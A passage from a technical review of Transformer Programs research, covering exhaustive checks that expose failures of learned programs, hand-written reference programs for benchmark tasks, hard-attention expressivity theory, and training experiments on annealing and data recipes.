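| Sum of counts (49) times its weight | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| All other terms | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count favours the wrong answer, but the sum of counts outweighs it. If the later head adds the counts only at positions that hold the same value, six copies give 36 and seven give 49, a wider gap than between the counts themselves. The programs had both operations before the training data changed, so retraining seems to have worked by adding the label and adjusting the weights, without adding a new way to count.

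The exhaustive checks used the hard model, not the extracted Python code. Their results apply to the code only if the conversion is exact, which is how Friedman and colleagues describe it.

### What a test sample can miss

The number of legal inputs differs enormously between tasks, while the number of training examples stays at about 16,000.

| Task | Legal inputs at the benchmark size | Largest share that 16,000 examples can cover |
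|---|---|---|
| Addition, with or without hints | 12,100 | all |
| Sorting, reversal | 19,530 | 82% |
| Dyck-1 | 32,768 | 49% |
| Histogram, double histogram, frequency ranking | 335,922 | 4.8% |
| Dyck-2 | about 1.07 billion | 0.0015% |

The totals for sorting and histogram assume that the benchmark's limit of eight symbols includes the special tokens, and the code Friedman and colleagues print confirms this. Their sorting program has only the digits 0 to 4 and three special tokens, and a program for double histogram, which needs no end marker, has the digits 0 to 5. Friedman and colleagues therefore can't have sampled 20,000 different inputs for sorting or reversal.

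For sorting, a training set of 16,000 different inputs would leave 3,530 unseen, and a test set of 2,000 would cover more than half of those. The test score would then be close to the true error rate on unseen inputs, but it wouldn't include errors on the training inputs, which a Transformer Program can also get wrong. For histogram, nearly all inputs are unseen, so a test sample measures whether the model generalises, but it can easily miss rare errors. The second histogram model fails on about one input in 8,000, and a random test set of 2,000 would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one failure would require about 23,000 test inputs.

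### Sorting: a repair that mostly failed

Sorting has far fewer possible inputs than histogram, but its errors were harder to remove. The best sorting program also had a perfect score on its sampled test set, but the check found that it fails on [3,3,3,3,3,3]. Lee and colleagues trained five models of the same size from different seeds, with three layers, sixteen heads and four lookup tables per layer, and ran each on all 19,530 inputs. Each model failed on between 4 and 20 inputs. The best program has the same seed as the model with nine failures, so they may be the same model.

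Lee and colleagues first tried the approach that had worked for histogram, adding inputs in which one value occurs many times. With 45% such examples, the programs from all five seeds sorted every list of six identical values correctly, but they made more errors overall. Smaller shares did even worse on average. Many of the remaining errors were on lists of five or six values in which one value occurs three or four times and the others once, so a second recipe added lists of this kind. The programs from every seed still failed on some inputs, again including some lists of identical values.

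The likely reason is that the added examples replaced other inputs. With five symbols and up to six positions, there are only 30 lists of identical values, so a recipe that samples them often will repeat the same few and include fewer distinct lists. Lee and colleagues therefore kept a set of ordinary examples without duplicates and added both kinds of difficult list to it. The table gives each recipe's number of failures among the 19,530 inputs.

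| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% high counts | 262 | 85 | 62 | 31 | 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% high counts | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 | 229.8 |
| 45% high counts | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% lists with a dominant value | 13 | 15 | 51 | 22 | 67 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary set kept, 30% difficult lists | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
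| Ordinary set kept, 50% difficult lists | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

One of the 30 retrained models sorts every input correctly. The recipe that produced it has a worse average than ordinary training because of one bad seed, but the median falls from nine failures to two. Increasing the share of difficult lists to 50% raised the median to 14, and every seed had failures. With this much variation between seeds, five runs per recipe are too few to tell whether keeping the ordinary set helped.

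The program from the successful seed sorts these inputs correctly, regardless of how many other attempts failed. Repeating the experiment will probably take many runs, but at this size they need little compute. Lee and colleagues estimate that all 35 retraining runs for histogram and sorting took between 3 and 8 GPU hours.

The difference between the two tasks may come from how the programs work. A histogram program needs a single count and the right weights to turn it into a label, so more examples of high counts address the error directly. The sorting program in the 2023 paper adds up many weak pieces of evidence about which value belongs at which position. If the later sorting programs work the same way, a change that fixes the output for one list can cause errors in others.

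### Failures across the nine tasks

Lee and colleagues checked a selected program for each task. The first five programs in the table come from ordinary training, and the other four come from training with changed data and, in some cases, larger models. Lengths exclude the special tokens.

| Task | Layers / heads / tables | Perfect on the sampled test? | Shortest reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
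| Histogram | 4 / 2 / 2 | yes | seven values |
| Sorting | 3 / 16 / 4 | yes | six values |
| Reversal | 4 / 16 / 4 | no | three values |
| Dyck-1 | 4 / 16 / 8 | no | fifteen brackets |
| Dyck-2 | 2 / 16 / 8 | no | fifteen brackets |
| Double histogram | 4 / 16 / 8 | yes | none up to seven values |
| Frequency ranking | 4 / 16 / 8 | no | two values |
| Addition | 4 / 24 / 8 | no | two one-digit numbers |
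| Addition with hints | 4 / 24 / 8 | no | a one-digit and a two-digit number |

Three of these programs had perfect scores on their test samples, but two of them fail on some inputs. The other six had already made errors on their test samples, so checking every input mainly reveals the lengths at which they fail.

The double histogram program passed, but the check stopped at inputs of seven values, and the changed training data included inputs of up to eight. The program could still fail on some of the 1,679,616 inputs of eight values from six symbols. The frequency ranking program's shortest failure has two values, which is outside the range of lengths the model was trained on, because its changed training data had at least three values per input. The program also ranks [1,3,4,3,4,4,4] wrongly, and that input's seven values are within the range.

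Some of the failing inputs are very simple:

| Task | Input | Program's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | [4,4,4,4,4,4,4] | [6,6,6,6,6,6,6] | [7,7,7,7,7,7,7] |
| Sorting | [3,3,3,3,3,3] | [1,3,3,3,3,3] | [3,3,3,3,3,3] |
| Reversal | [3,1,3] | [3,3,3] | [3,1,3] |
| Addition | 19+22 | 31 | 41 |
| Addition with hints | 9+99 | 107 | 108 |

The sorting program outputs a 1 that isn't in the list, which a routine that only moves values around could not do. When six values are drawn at random from 0 to 4, the smallest is 3 only about 0.4% of the time, so a program that relies on position would learn to put a smaller number first. The reversal input reads the same in both directions, so the correct output is the input unchanged. Lists of three values make up 125 of the 19,530 inputs, so training on randomly chosen inputs would give them little weight.

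In one of the two addition errors, 19+22, the program gets the units digit right but loses the carry. In the other, 9+99, it carries correctly but gets the units digit wrong.

Both bracket programs fail by labelling an invalid string P, meaning that it could still become balanced. In the Dyck-1 example, the string has more closing than opening brackets, but the last label is P. In the Dyck-2 example, a brace closes a parenthesis at position 8. The program correctly outputs F there but changes to P at the next position, although no later bracket can make the string valid.

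### The cost of checking

For double histogram, Lee and colleagues used the solver for inputs of up to six values, not counting the start marker. The query for six values took 5,923 seconds, or about 100 minutes. For seven values, the solver had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs instead and found no errors.

At the shorter length, there are only 46,656 inputs of six values, so running them all is also more direct. A solver would be most useful where there are too many inputs to run, as in Dyck-2, which has a billion strings. The solver found a counterexample for the two-layer Dyck-2 program, but that program already made errors on about 4% of its test strings. For a later six-layer version, the solver reached its time limit, and the known failure came from the ordinary test set. Lee and colleagues report no case where the solver proved a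 program correct on a domain too large to run in full. They also caution that the time for double histogram reflects one program and one way of encoding it, so other tasks may be faster or slower.

Checking every input becomes impractical at sizes not far above the benchmark's. With the maximum length raised to 16 tokens and the same six symbols, the histogram task has about 564 billion inputs, which would take six and a half days to check at a million inputs per second. If the vocabulary also doubles to 16, which includes two special tokens and 14 symbols, the check would take more than five thousand years.

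## Which tasks the architecture can express

When a learned program fails at a task, either the Transformer Program architecture cannot express a solution or training did not find one. A correct Transformer Program written by hand shows that a solution exists, which rules out the first explanation.

For inputs of bounded length, a large enough model can always express a solution. A categorical head can copy the token at position 1 to every other position, because every row of its predicate may point to the same key value. One such head per position gives each position the whole input, with the start marker standing in for positions that a short string doesn't reach. Lookup tables can then compute the output, because a table that reads two variables can act as a logic gate, and enough two-input gates can compute any function of a finite input. Every benchmark task is therefore expressible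 at lengths 8 and 16, so it is more useful to ask how many layers, heads and table entries a correct program needs.

### Reversal in two layers

Reversal is the clearest case, because a tiny program solves it. Friedman and colleagues print one, adapted from the RASP solution, with one categorical head in each of two layers and a lookup table between them. With END for the end marker, it amounts to this:

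```
length  = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, key == END), positions)
targets = length - positions
output  = aggregate(select(targets, positions, ==), tokens)
```

The first line is the first-layer head. Whatever token a position holds, the head looks for the end marker and copies its position. The second line is the lookup table, which reads that number and the current position and returns the difference. The last line is the second-layer head, which goes to the position that the table returned and copies the token there. On "abbc", the program computes the following:

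| Position | Token | length | targets | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 5 | 5 | end |
| 1 | a | 5 | 4 | c |
| 2 | b | 5 | 3 | b |
| 3 | b | 5 | 2 | b |
| 4 | c | 5 | 1 | a |
| 5 | end | 5 | 0 | start |

Positions 1 to 4 spell "cbba", and the scoring ignores the two markers.

The original RASP program computes a string's length without an end marker. It averages a variable that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/n for a string of n tokens, and then inverts the result. Categorical heads can't average, so Friedman and colleagues get the length from the end marker.

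The table has 64 entries when k is 8 and 256 when k is 16. The rule is the same at every input length, although k has to grow with the length. The program also handles [3,1,3], on which the learned program of Lee and colleagues fails. For this input, position 2 has to copy its own token, which a head does when nothing else matches.

Reversal probably needs at least two layers with this few heads. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this task and got an average accuracy of 99.9% with two layers of one head each. Removing a layer cut this to 23.1%, and a single layer with two heads reached 41.2%. The position to copy from depends on the sequence length, which must be computed before a head can copy the right token.

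### Reference programs for seven tasks

Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs for seven of their nine tasks, all except double histogram and addition with hints. The table gives the size of each program and, for comparison, the size of the transformer compiled from Weiss and colleagues' corresponding RASP program.

| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer | RASP version: layers / heads per layer |
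|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Sorting | 3 | 0 | one per symbol | 2 / 1 |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 / 1 |
| Addition of n-digit numbers | n + 2 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | one per symbol | one per symbol | 3 / 2 |

Lee and colleagues point out that these sizes are sufficient but not minimal, because some of the heads they count do nothing in some layers. The layer and head counts also leave out the size of the lookup tables and the number of variables each table reads, which can add more complexity than the layers and heads do.

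The reference program for Dyck-1 is much larger than necessary, since two layers are enough. In the first layer, one numerical head counts the opening brackets so far and another counts the closing ones. This works because heads on the bracket tasks can only look back. A lookup table compares the counts and returns "negative", "zero" or "positive". In the second layer, a categorical head looks for the closest "negative" at or before the current position. If there is none, it attends to the start marker, which is "zero". A second table returns F if the head found a "negative", and otherwise T for a balance of zero and P for a positive one. On "()())", the balances are 1, 0, 1, 0 and −1, and the labels are PTPTF.

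Dyck-2 is harder because a head has to find the most recent bracket still open. For this, Weiss and colleagues had to add an operation to RASP that picks the highest-scoring of several matching positions. Friedman and colleagues decided against a general version because it would require ranking all key values for each query value instead of choosing a single match. But their heads already default to the closest match, which is the most recent one when a head can only look back. A head can therefore find the right opening bracket if earlier parts of the program have computed the nesting depth.

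Double histogram has no reference program, but it also fits in two layers with one numerical head each. The first head counts how often the token at each position occurs, and a lookup table turns the count into a categorical variable so that heads can match on it. The second head counts the positions that have the same count. A token that occurs three times accounts for three of those positions, so another lookup table divides the second count by the first to get the number of distinct tokens that occur equally often.

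| Token | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of this token | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positions with the same count | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the start marker counted itself, it would be included among the values that occur once. Friedman and colleagues' program avoids this by matching the start marker with the padding symbol, which never occurs in the input. Since a program this small can do the task, the low scores of some training runs can't be due to a lack of expressive power.

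### Comparisons, ties and carries

Three operations that are easy in ordinary code are awkward in a Transformer Program, and each affects a different task.

Sorting needs a "less than" comparison, which a predicate can't express, so the reference program counts instead, as in a counting sort. One numerical head per symbol counts that symbol across the input, and the next layer computes running totals of the counts, starting from the smallest symbol. For [2,0,2,1], the counts of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 2, and the running totals are 1, 2 and 4. Each output position takes the first symbol whose running total is at least as large as the position, which gives [0,1,2,2].

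This approach needs more heads as the vocabulary grows. Sorting has five symbols at the benchmark size and would have 13 with a vocabulary of 16. Friedman and colleagues tried fewer than five numerical heads per layer, but their programs still sorted short lists almost perfectly with a different method. Ordinary transformers also seem to sort by counting. Weiss and colleagues found that a single layer sorts as well as two, and the attention patterns suggested that the model was counting symbols rather than comparing them.

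Frequency ranking also has to break ties by first appearance, and no predicate can test whether one position comes before another. A program can still find first appearances. For example, a head at the start marker that matches 4s selects the closest one, which is the earliest 4 in the input, and a second-layer head can copy its position to the rest of the sequence. The program must then order up to six values by their counts and first positions.

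Lee and colleagues do this with one huge lookup table. It reads the statistics of every symbol along with the output position, and returns the symbol that belongs there. By their estimate its size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V the number of symbols. At the benchmark size, N is 8 and V is 6, so this is

8⁶ = 262,144

entries, or 4,096 times as many as in an ordinary table with k = 8. The task has only 335,922 possible inputs, so the table is nearly as large as a list of all of them. With 14 symbols and sequences of 16, the same formula gives 16¹⁴, about 72 quadrillion.

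The trained models could not have learned this program, because each of their tables takes only two variables as input. A different program stays within that limit by comparing the symbols in pairs. Six symbols form 15 pairs, and each pair needs three tables: one to compare the counts, one to compare the first positions, and one to combine the two results. More tables count how many symbols come ahead of each one, which gives its rank, and then match the ranks with output positions. The whole program needs about 80 tables in eight layers, with fewer than 6,000 entries in total. This is an untested outline, and a shorter program may exist. It is still much larger than the largest models that Lee and colleagues trained on this task, which had 32 tables in four layers.

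Addition is difficult because of carries. Lee and colleagues give each column one of three states. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more generates a carry, one that adds up to 8 or less blocks it, and one that adds up to exactly 9 passes on whatever comes in. For 47+58, this gives:

| Column | Sum of the two digits | State | Carry in | Carry out | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 15 | generates | 0 | 1 | 5 |
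| Tens | 9 | passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 0 | blocks | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The tens digit of a sum depends on the carry from the units column, and in a sum such as 9999+0001, the carry has to pass through every column. The reference program moves the carry one column per layer, so it uses n layers for n-digit numbers, plus two to collect the digits and write the answer. Two-digit sums therefore take four layers.

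Here too, a shallower program exists for longer numbers. Two neighbouring blocks of columns can merge into one block with a single state. If the left block passes, the merged block takes the right block's state, and otherwise it keeps the left block's state. Each round doubles the block size, so eight columns need three rounds instead of eight.

The reference program also solves a slightly easier task than the one in the benchmark. It pads both numbers to n digits and always writes n + 1 digits, so 9+9 becomes 09+09 = 018. In the benchmark, the numbers vary in length and the answer has no leading zero, so the first output digit depends on the last carry. For example, 47+58 gives 105, but 47+51 gives 98. A program must also find the plus sign before it can line up the digits, much as the reversal program finds the end marker.

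### What the theory of hard attention proves

The proofs that hard attention is weaker than ordinary attention concern inputs of unlimited length.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) studies transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position, as categorical heads do. Its main theorem applies to any such transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads. For any fraction C below 1 and every sufficiently long input length n, one can fix some of the input symbols so that at least Cn remain free but the output depends on at most c of the free ones, where c does not grow with n. The proof picks symbols that attract the heads' attention, one layer at a time, until the heads attend to almost nothing else.

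This rules out any task in which every symbol matters, such as parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. Flipping any free bit changes the right answer, but the transformer ignores most of them. The same argument applies to checking whether brackets balance, even with only one type of bracket. Hahn fixes the first fifth of the string as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing ones, so whether the string balances still depends on the middle, which the transformer mostly ignores. By contrast, a hard-attention transformer can check whether a string consists only of 1s, because a head can look for a 0, and finding one means the answer is no.

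Hahn's theorem assumes no bound on what a position can store or compute, so bigger lookup tables or a larger k would not get around it. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) made the limit more precise in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proving that such transformers can only recognise languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that logic circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Parity is the standard example of a problem outside AC⁰.

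*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) gives the key idea of the proof. With one copied value per head, the number of states a position can be in grows only polynomially with input length, so a shallow circuit can list every state and compare all the attention scores. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* that these models also cannot recognise some languages in AC⁰. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) report in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that additional layers and position information each let these models recognise more languages.

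None of this applies to a Transformer Program with numerical heads. A numerical head adds up every match, so fixing some of the input symbols cannot stop it from counting the others. Parity then takes one layer, with a head that counts the 1s and a table that maps each possible count to even or odd. The most similar head in the theory averages over all the best-matching positions, and Hao and colleagues show that transformers with such heads can recognise languages outside AC⁰.

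The theory also doesn't explain failures on short inputs. Hahn's theorem applies only when n is sufficiently large, and for strings of fifteen brackets a correct program exists even with categorical heads alone. Consistent with this, the categorical-only models scored above 99% on both bracket tasks. The theorem doesn't limit reversal at any length, since the two-layer program for it uses only categorical heads.

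The limits on hard attention don't apply to transformers in general. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs an ordinary transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy.

### What the failing tasks demand

Run-length encoding seems to be the only failing task without a published correct program. To turn "aaabcc" into "a3b1c2", a program has to find where each run starts, number the runs from left to right, measure them, and write two symbols for each. Numbering is the difficult part because it requires counting the run starts before each position, and a head can't count only what comes before it unless it is restricted to earlier positions.

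The doubling trick for carries also works here. Each position starts with a 1 if a run begins there and a 0 otherwise. It then adds the total held one position back, then two back, then four back, and these three rounds are enough for eight positions. The remaining steps take a few more layers. The model that Sochirca and colleagues trained had only one layer, so its heads could not use each other's results, and it was probably too small for an exact solution.

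The table lists the four tasks on which learned programs clearly fail, with the resources a correct program needs for each. The pairwise and doubling programs are outlines that nobody appears to have built.

| Task | What it demands | Is a correct program known? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency ranking | counting, ordering by count, breaking ties by first appearance | yes, but the reference program needs a table that reads many variables | 2 layers and a table of roughly N^V entries (262,144 at the benchmark size), or about 80 small tables in 8 layers |
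| Addition | passing carries between columns, lining up numbers of different lengths | yes for numbers padded to a fixed width; none published for varying widths | n + 2 layers for n digits, or fewer for long numbers by merging columns |
| Run-length encoding | numbering the runs, measuring them, writing two symbols for each | none published, but an outline exists | about log₂ N layers to number the runs, plus a few more |
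| Reversal at length 16 | copying from a position that depends on the length of the string | yes | 2 layers with one head each and a table of 256 entries |

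## Training experiments on why programs fall short

A program with two layers and one head in each can correctly reverse sequences of length 16, but ordinary training doesn't find it. To test where training goes wrong, Friedman and colleagues started with parts of this program in place and checked whether gradient descent could learn the rest.

### Starting reversal from the solution

In the correct program, the first head copies the position of the end marker, a lookup table subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues divided the choices behind this program into five groups. These are the reads of each head (which variables serve as query, key and value), the predicate of each head, and the reads of the lookup table.

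In each experiment, they started some of these groups at the correct values and the others at random ones, then trained the two-layer model for 100 epochs instead of the usual 250. Training could still change the correct values. The contents of the lookup table and the classifier's weights always started at random. The table gives the token accuracy (%) of the resulting program in three runs.

| What started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
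|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| Only the table contents and the classifier | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| These and the lookup table's reads | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| These and the first head's predicate | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| These and the first head's reads | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| These and the second head's predicate | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |
| These and the second head's reads | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |

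The rows differ only in their starting point, so a lack of expressive power can't explain the gap between 24% and 99.9%. This is the most direct evidence for Friedman and colleagues' view that the search is the main obstacle.

Training failed when any one of three attention components started at random. The paper concludes that this is true of all four, but the predicate in the first head was an exception. When it started at random, one run still reached 99.1%, and the other two did about as well as the worst run that started with all the attention choices in place. This predicate has an unusually simple solution, since every row has to point to the end marker.

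The number of options doesn't explain which parts are hard to learn. In a model with one categorical head and one lookup table per layer, the first head chooses its query, key and value from two variables (tokens and positions), which gives eight combinations. Two of these are correct, because all rows of the predicate are the same and the choice of query makes no difference. All three runs failed, but random picks would also miss three times in a row about 42% of the time, so the failures are no evidence that training did better than guessing. The lookup table fills two slots from three variables, and two of its nine combinations are correct. All three runs scored about 95%, which random picks would achieve about 1% of the time. Training can therefore find the right inputs for a table when the attention around it is already correct.

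Friedman and colleagues suggest that the attention layers are more likely to get stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the model worse even though a much better solution exists. The experiment covers one task with three runs per condition, and it can't be repeated for a task without a known solution. The third run in the second row started with all the right attention choices and still ended at 80.8%, so training either failed to learn the subtraction or moved away from the solution.

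### Losses when choices become discrete

A model can also learn a task while its choices are still blended and then lose the ability as annealing makes those choices discrete. Lee and colleagues tracked this on addition, using a model with four layers, 24 heads and eight lookup tables per layer.

At epoch 71 of 500, the soft model got 90.50% of its sums completely right. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from that checkpoint, and it got 14.16% right on 5,000 examples. The true drop in accuracy may be a little larger, because the program's scorer ignores the filler after a short answer and the soft model's scorer counts it. After training continued to the end of annealing, the finished model scored 56.12%.

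The collapse at epoch 71 is unsurprising because, if the run followed the default schedule, the temperature was still about 1.3. At that temperature, without the added randomness, two options with scores 2 and 1 get shares of about 68% and 32%. Extraction keeps only the first, although later parts of the network have learned to use both.

A blend can also do things that no finished program can. For example, if the predicate row for query value 2 puts half its weight on key value 0 and half on key value 1, it matches every key smaller than 2. A finished predicate can't express this "less than" comparison. A high score for the blend therefore doesn't prove that a similar discrete program would do well.

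The soft peak isn't a reliable guide for choosing a run either. The best finished model in that group of addition runs scored 69.60%, and it came from a seed that didn't have the highest soft peak.

Double histogram, a task with a small known solution, shows the same drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained five seeds for 300 epochs on an altered set of examples, and every soft model exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy at some point. The finished programs scored 32.0%, 92.1%, 77.3%, 96.9% and 100%. All five networks learned the task, but the seed affected how much of the solution was lost during annealing. This may also be why other groups got such different scores on double histogram, although nobody has published the soft scores of those runs.

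Lee and colleagues tried two changes to this stage of training. One was entropy regularization, which normally penalizes choices that remain evenly blended. On addition data balanced for carries, mean token accuracy rose from 91.61% to 93.03%, though it improved for only three of five seeds and fell for the other two. These runs also lasted twice as long and used more data, so the penalty may not have caused the gain.

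The other change was to raise and lower the temperature in three cycles, starting from 2 instead of 3. On frequency ranking, mean token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 55.38%, and every seed scored below 60%. Repeatedly raising the temperature might undo correct choices learned earlier in training, but the data also differed from the data in the comparison runs, so the schedule alone may not account for the drop.

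### Deeper models and more data

Lee and colleagues hand-wrote six-layer programs for the bracket tasks, but their baseline models had at most four layers. They therefore trained six-layer models with 16 heads and eight lookup tables per layer. The table gives sequence accuracy (%) on 2,000 test strings.

| Task | Best baseline model | Six layers, five seeds | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
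| Dyck-1 | 98.60 | 97.55, 97.20, 90.15, 96.05, 94.95 | 95.18 |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75 | 81.90, 91.70, 86.50, 84.40, 96.50 | 88.20 |

No six-layer model beat the best baseline on Dyck-1, and only one did on Dyck-2. It got 15 more strings right out of 2,000, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favors the baselines, because each baseline score is the best of 240 runs, while each task had only five six-layer runs.

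There is no sign that the programs fell short because they had too few layers, and two layers are enough in principle for Dyck-1. Extra layers also make the search harder, because heads in later layers have more variables to choose from. With eight categorical heads and eight lookup tables per layer, a head in the second layer chooses each input from 18 categorical variables, and a head in the sixth layer chooses from 82.

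Training on more data lowered accuracy on frequency ranking. Lee and colleagues trained models with four layers, 16 heads and two lookup tables per layer on either 16,200 or 40,500 randomly generated examples (they requested 20,000 and 50,000 and held some back). Mean token accuracy fell from 81.78% with the smaller set to 69.16% with the larger one. The best run with more data scored 70.11%, and the worst run with less data scored 80.90%, so differences between seeds can't explain the drop.

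The result is odd, and Lee and colleagues don't give a cause. Both groups trained for 250 epochs, so the larger set allowed about 20,000 weight updates instead of about 8,000, which should have helped if anything. The larger sample may have contained harder inputs. Only 1,554 inputs have four values or fewer, so a generator that avoids repeats soon runs out of them and has to add longer ones. This would also affect the test inputs if they came from the same sample, but the effect seems too small to explain the 12-point difference.

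Other evidence suggests that a shortage of examples isn't the main problem. The Delft students' frequency-ranking scores on longer inputs stayed near 50% as they increased the training data twentyfold. Menon and Beloglazov report generating new examples in every epoch, which at 20,000 per epoch comes to five million over a run. Their unmodified programs still scored only 72.00% on reversal at length 16, and 41.83% at that length with twice the vocabulary.

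### Different training examples

Changing which examples the model trains on has worked better than adding more of the same kind. It fixed the histogram programs completely, but it fixed the sorting programs in only one run out of 30. Lee and colleagues also tried it on addition, frequency ranking and double histogram.

For addition, their recipe controls the lengths of the two numbers so that 55% of sums have two two-digit numbers, 25% have two one-digit numbers, and 20% have one of each. They first applied it to models with the same layers, heads and tables as the baseline, then trained larger models. The table gives the sequence accuracy (%) of one selected run in each case.

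| Task | Baseline | New length mix, same layers, heads and tables | New length mix, 24 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.73 | 58.48 | 76.30 |
| Addition with hints | 39.66 | 65.20 | 84.22 |

The middle column comes closest to testing the length mix, but the number of requested examples also rose from 20,000 to 50,000, and the cardinality for plain addition rose from 13 to 16. Only 12,100 sums are possible, so the baseline's training data could already have included nearly all of them. The larger data set may have helped mainly by allowing more weight updates per epoch.

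In the last column, the models also had 24 heads instead of 16, the plain addition model had eight lookup tables per layer instead of two, and training lasted 150 epochs for addition and 500 for addition with hints.

The recipe also allows repeated examples and doesn't keep training and test inputs apart. If the test sums came from the same generator, more than 90% of them also occurred in training, so the 76.30% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the program handles new sums. The program would be getting nearly a quarter of its answers wrong on a test made up mostly of sums from its training data.

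The reported gain on frequency ranking is less certain. Lee and colleagues noticed that many errors involved ties, so they aimed for 40% of examples to have at least three values tied for most frequent. About 13.5% of random inputs of seven values have such a tie. Sequence accuracy rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, and token accuracy from 82.89% to 86.18%.

These scores come from different kinds of model and different tests. The baseline was chosen by its hard score, while the new scores come from a soft model, and the addition results show how far a soft score can fall once the choices become discrete. The test inputs changed along with the training inputs, and it is unclear whether they became easier or harder. For example, if every value in an input occurs once, the correct ranking is the input itself. Lee and colleagues also requested five times as many examples, raised the cardinality from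 8 to 9 and dropped inputs of one or two values. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ties.

The double histogram experiment controlled how often the most frequent value occurs, so that 25% of examples have no repeats and 5% have a value that occurs five times or more. The best program's sequence accuracy rose from 97.45% to 100%. But four of the five seeds lost accuracy during annealing, and the finished programs' mean accuracy was only about 80%.

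### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues changed the architecture and the annealing method instead of the data. One change replaces softmax, the usual rule for turning scores into a blend, with sparsemax. Softmax gives every option some weight, while sparsemax can give an option a weight of exactly zero. With scores 2 and 1 at temperature 2, and ignoring the added randomness, softmax gives weights of about 62% and 38%, while sparsemax gives 75% and 25%. At temperature 1, softmax gives about 73% and 27%, and sparsemax already gives 100% and 0%.

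Their method moves from one rule to the other as the temperature τ falls:

y = (1 − α) · y_soft + α · y_sparse, where α = (τ₁ − τ) / (τ₁ − τ₂)

Here y_soft and y_sparse are the shares under each rule, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the temperatures at which the transition starts and ends. At τ₁, α is 0 and the model uses only softmax. Halfway between τ₁ and τ₂ it uses the average of the two rules, and at τ₂ it uses only sparsemax. The aim is for the model to try many options early and settle on a few later.

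Another change concerns the categorical heads. Each head now mixes its strict matching rule with a graded score for how well each key fits the query:

A = g · A_cat + (1 − g) · A_score

A small network computes the weight g from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the strict attention pattern and a reference pattern (a measure of how different the two distributions are). A large divergence counts as uncertainty and is meant to shift weight towards the graded score.

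The reference pattern starts out uniform and moves towards the strict pattern as the temperature falls. At the final temperature of 0.01, the uniform part has a weight of 0.3%, so the two patterns are almost identical. The divergence is then close to zero for every query and g is nearly constant, so by the end of training the head can hardly respond to uncertainty.

The third change adds position information to the numbers that numerical heads sum. Two values that occur equally often can then produce different totals, which could help break ties in frequency ranking. But the total depends on the positions of all the copies, while the tie-breaking rule depends only on the position of the first.

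These additions weaken the properties that made the original design readable. A lookup table over counts can be written out in full because counts are whole numbers with a known maximum, and adding position information removes that guarantee. A head with g between 0 and 1 also returns a mixture instead of a single symbol. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe extraction as essentially unchanged, but the code they print contains only strict matching rules, and they don't explain how it reproduces the graded part of a head.

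The table gives their token accuracies (%) and program lengths on short inputs. The last column gives scores for the original architecture from Oosterlaar and colleagues, who used the published model sizes.

| Task | Original, their rerun (lines) | Modified (lines) | Original, Oosterlaar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.74 (859) | 99.99 (779) | 99.89 |
| Histogram | 99.94 (199) | 99.95 (189) | 99.99 |
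| Sorting | 99.98 (945) | 99.86 (895) | 100.00 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.69 (1,297) | 99.93 (1,086) | 99.65 |
| Dyck-2 | 97.98 (1,316) | 98.14 (1,065) | 99.22 |
| Double histogram | 66.78 (586) | 91.81 (513) | 99.67 |
| Frequency ranking | 76.44 (1,334) | 80.80 (894) | 82.39 |

The modified programs are shorter on every task, but they are clearly more accurate than the rerun baseline only on double histogram and frequency ranking. The original architecture has scored higher on both tasks when others trained it, so the 25-point gain on double histogram is due more to a poor baseline run than to the new design.

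Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested every combination of the three changes on frequency ranking:

| Blended annealing | Mixed attention | Position information | Token accuracy (%) | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80.80 | 894 |
| yes | yes | no | 78.25 | 850 |
| yes | no | yes | 75.01 | 939 |
| no | yes | yes | 78.62 | 938 |
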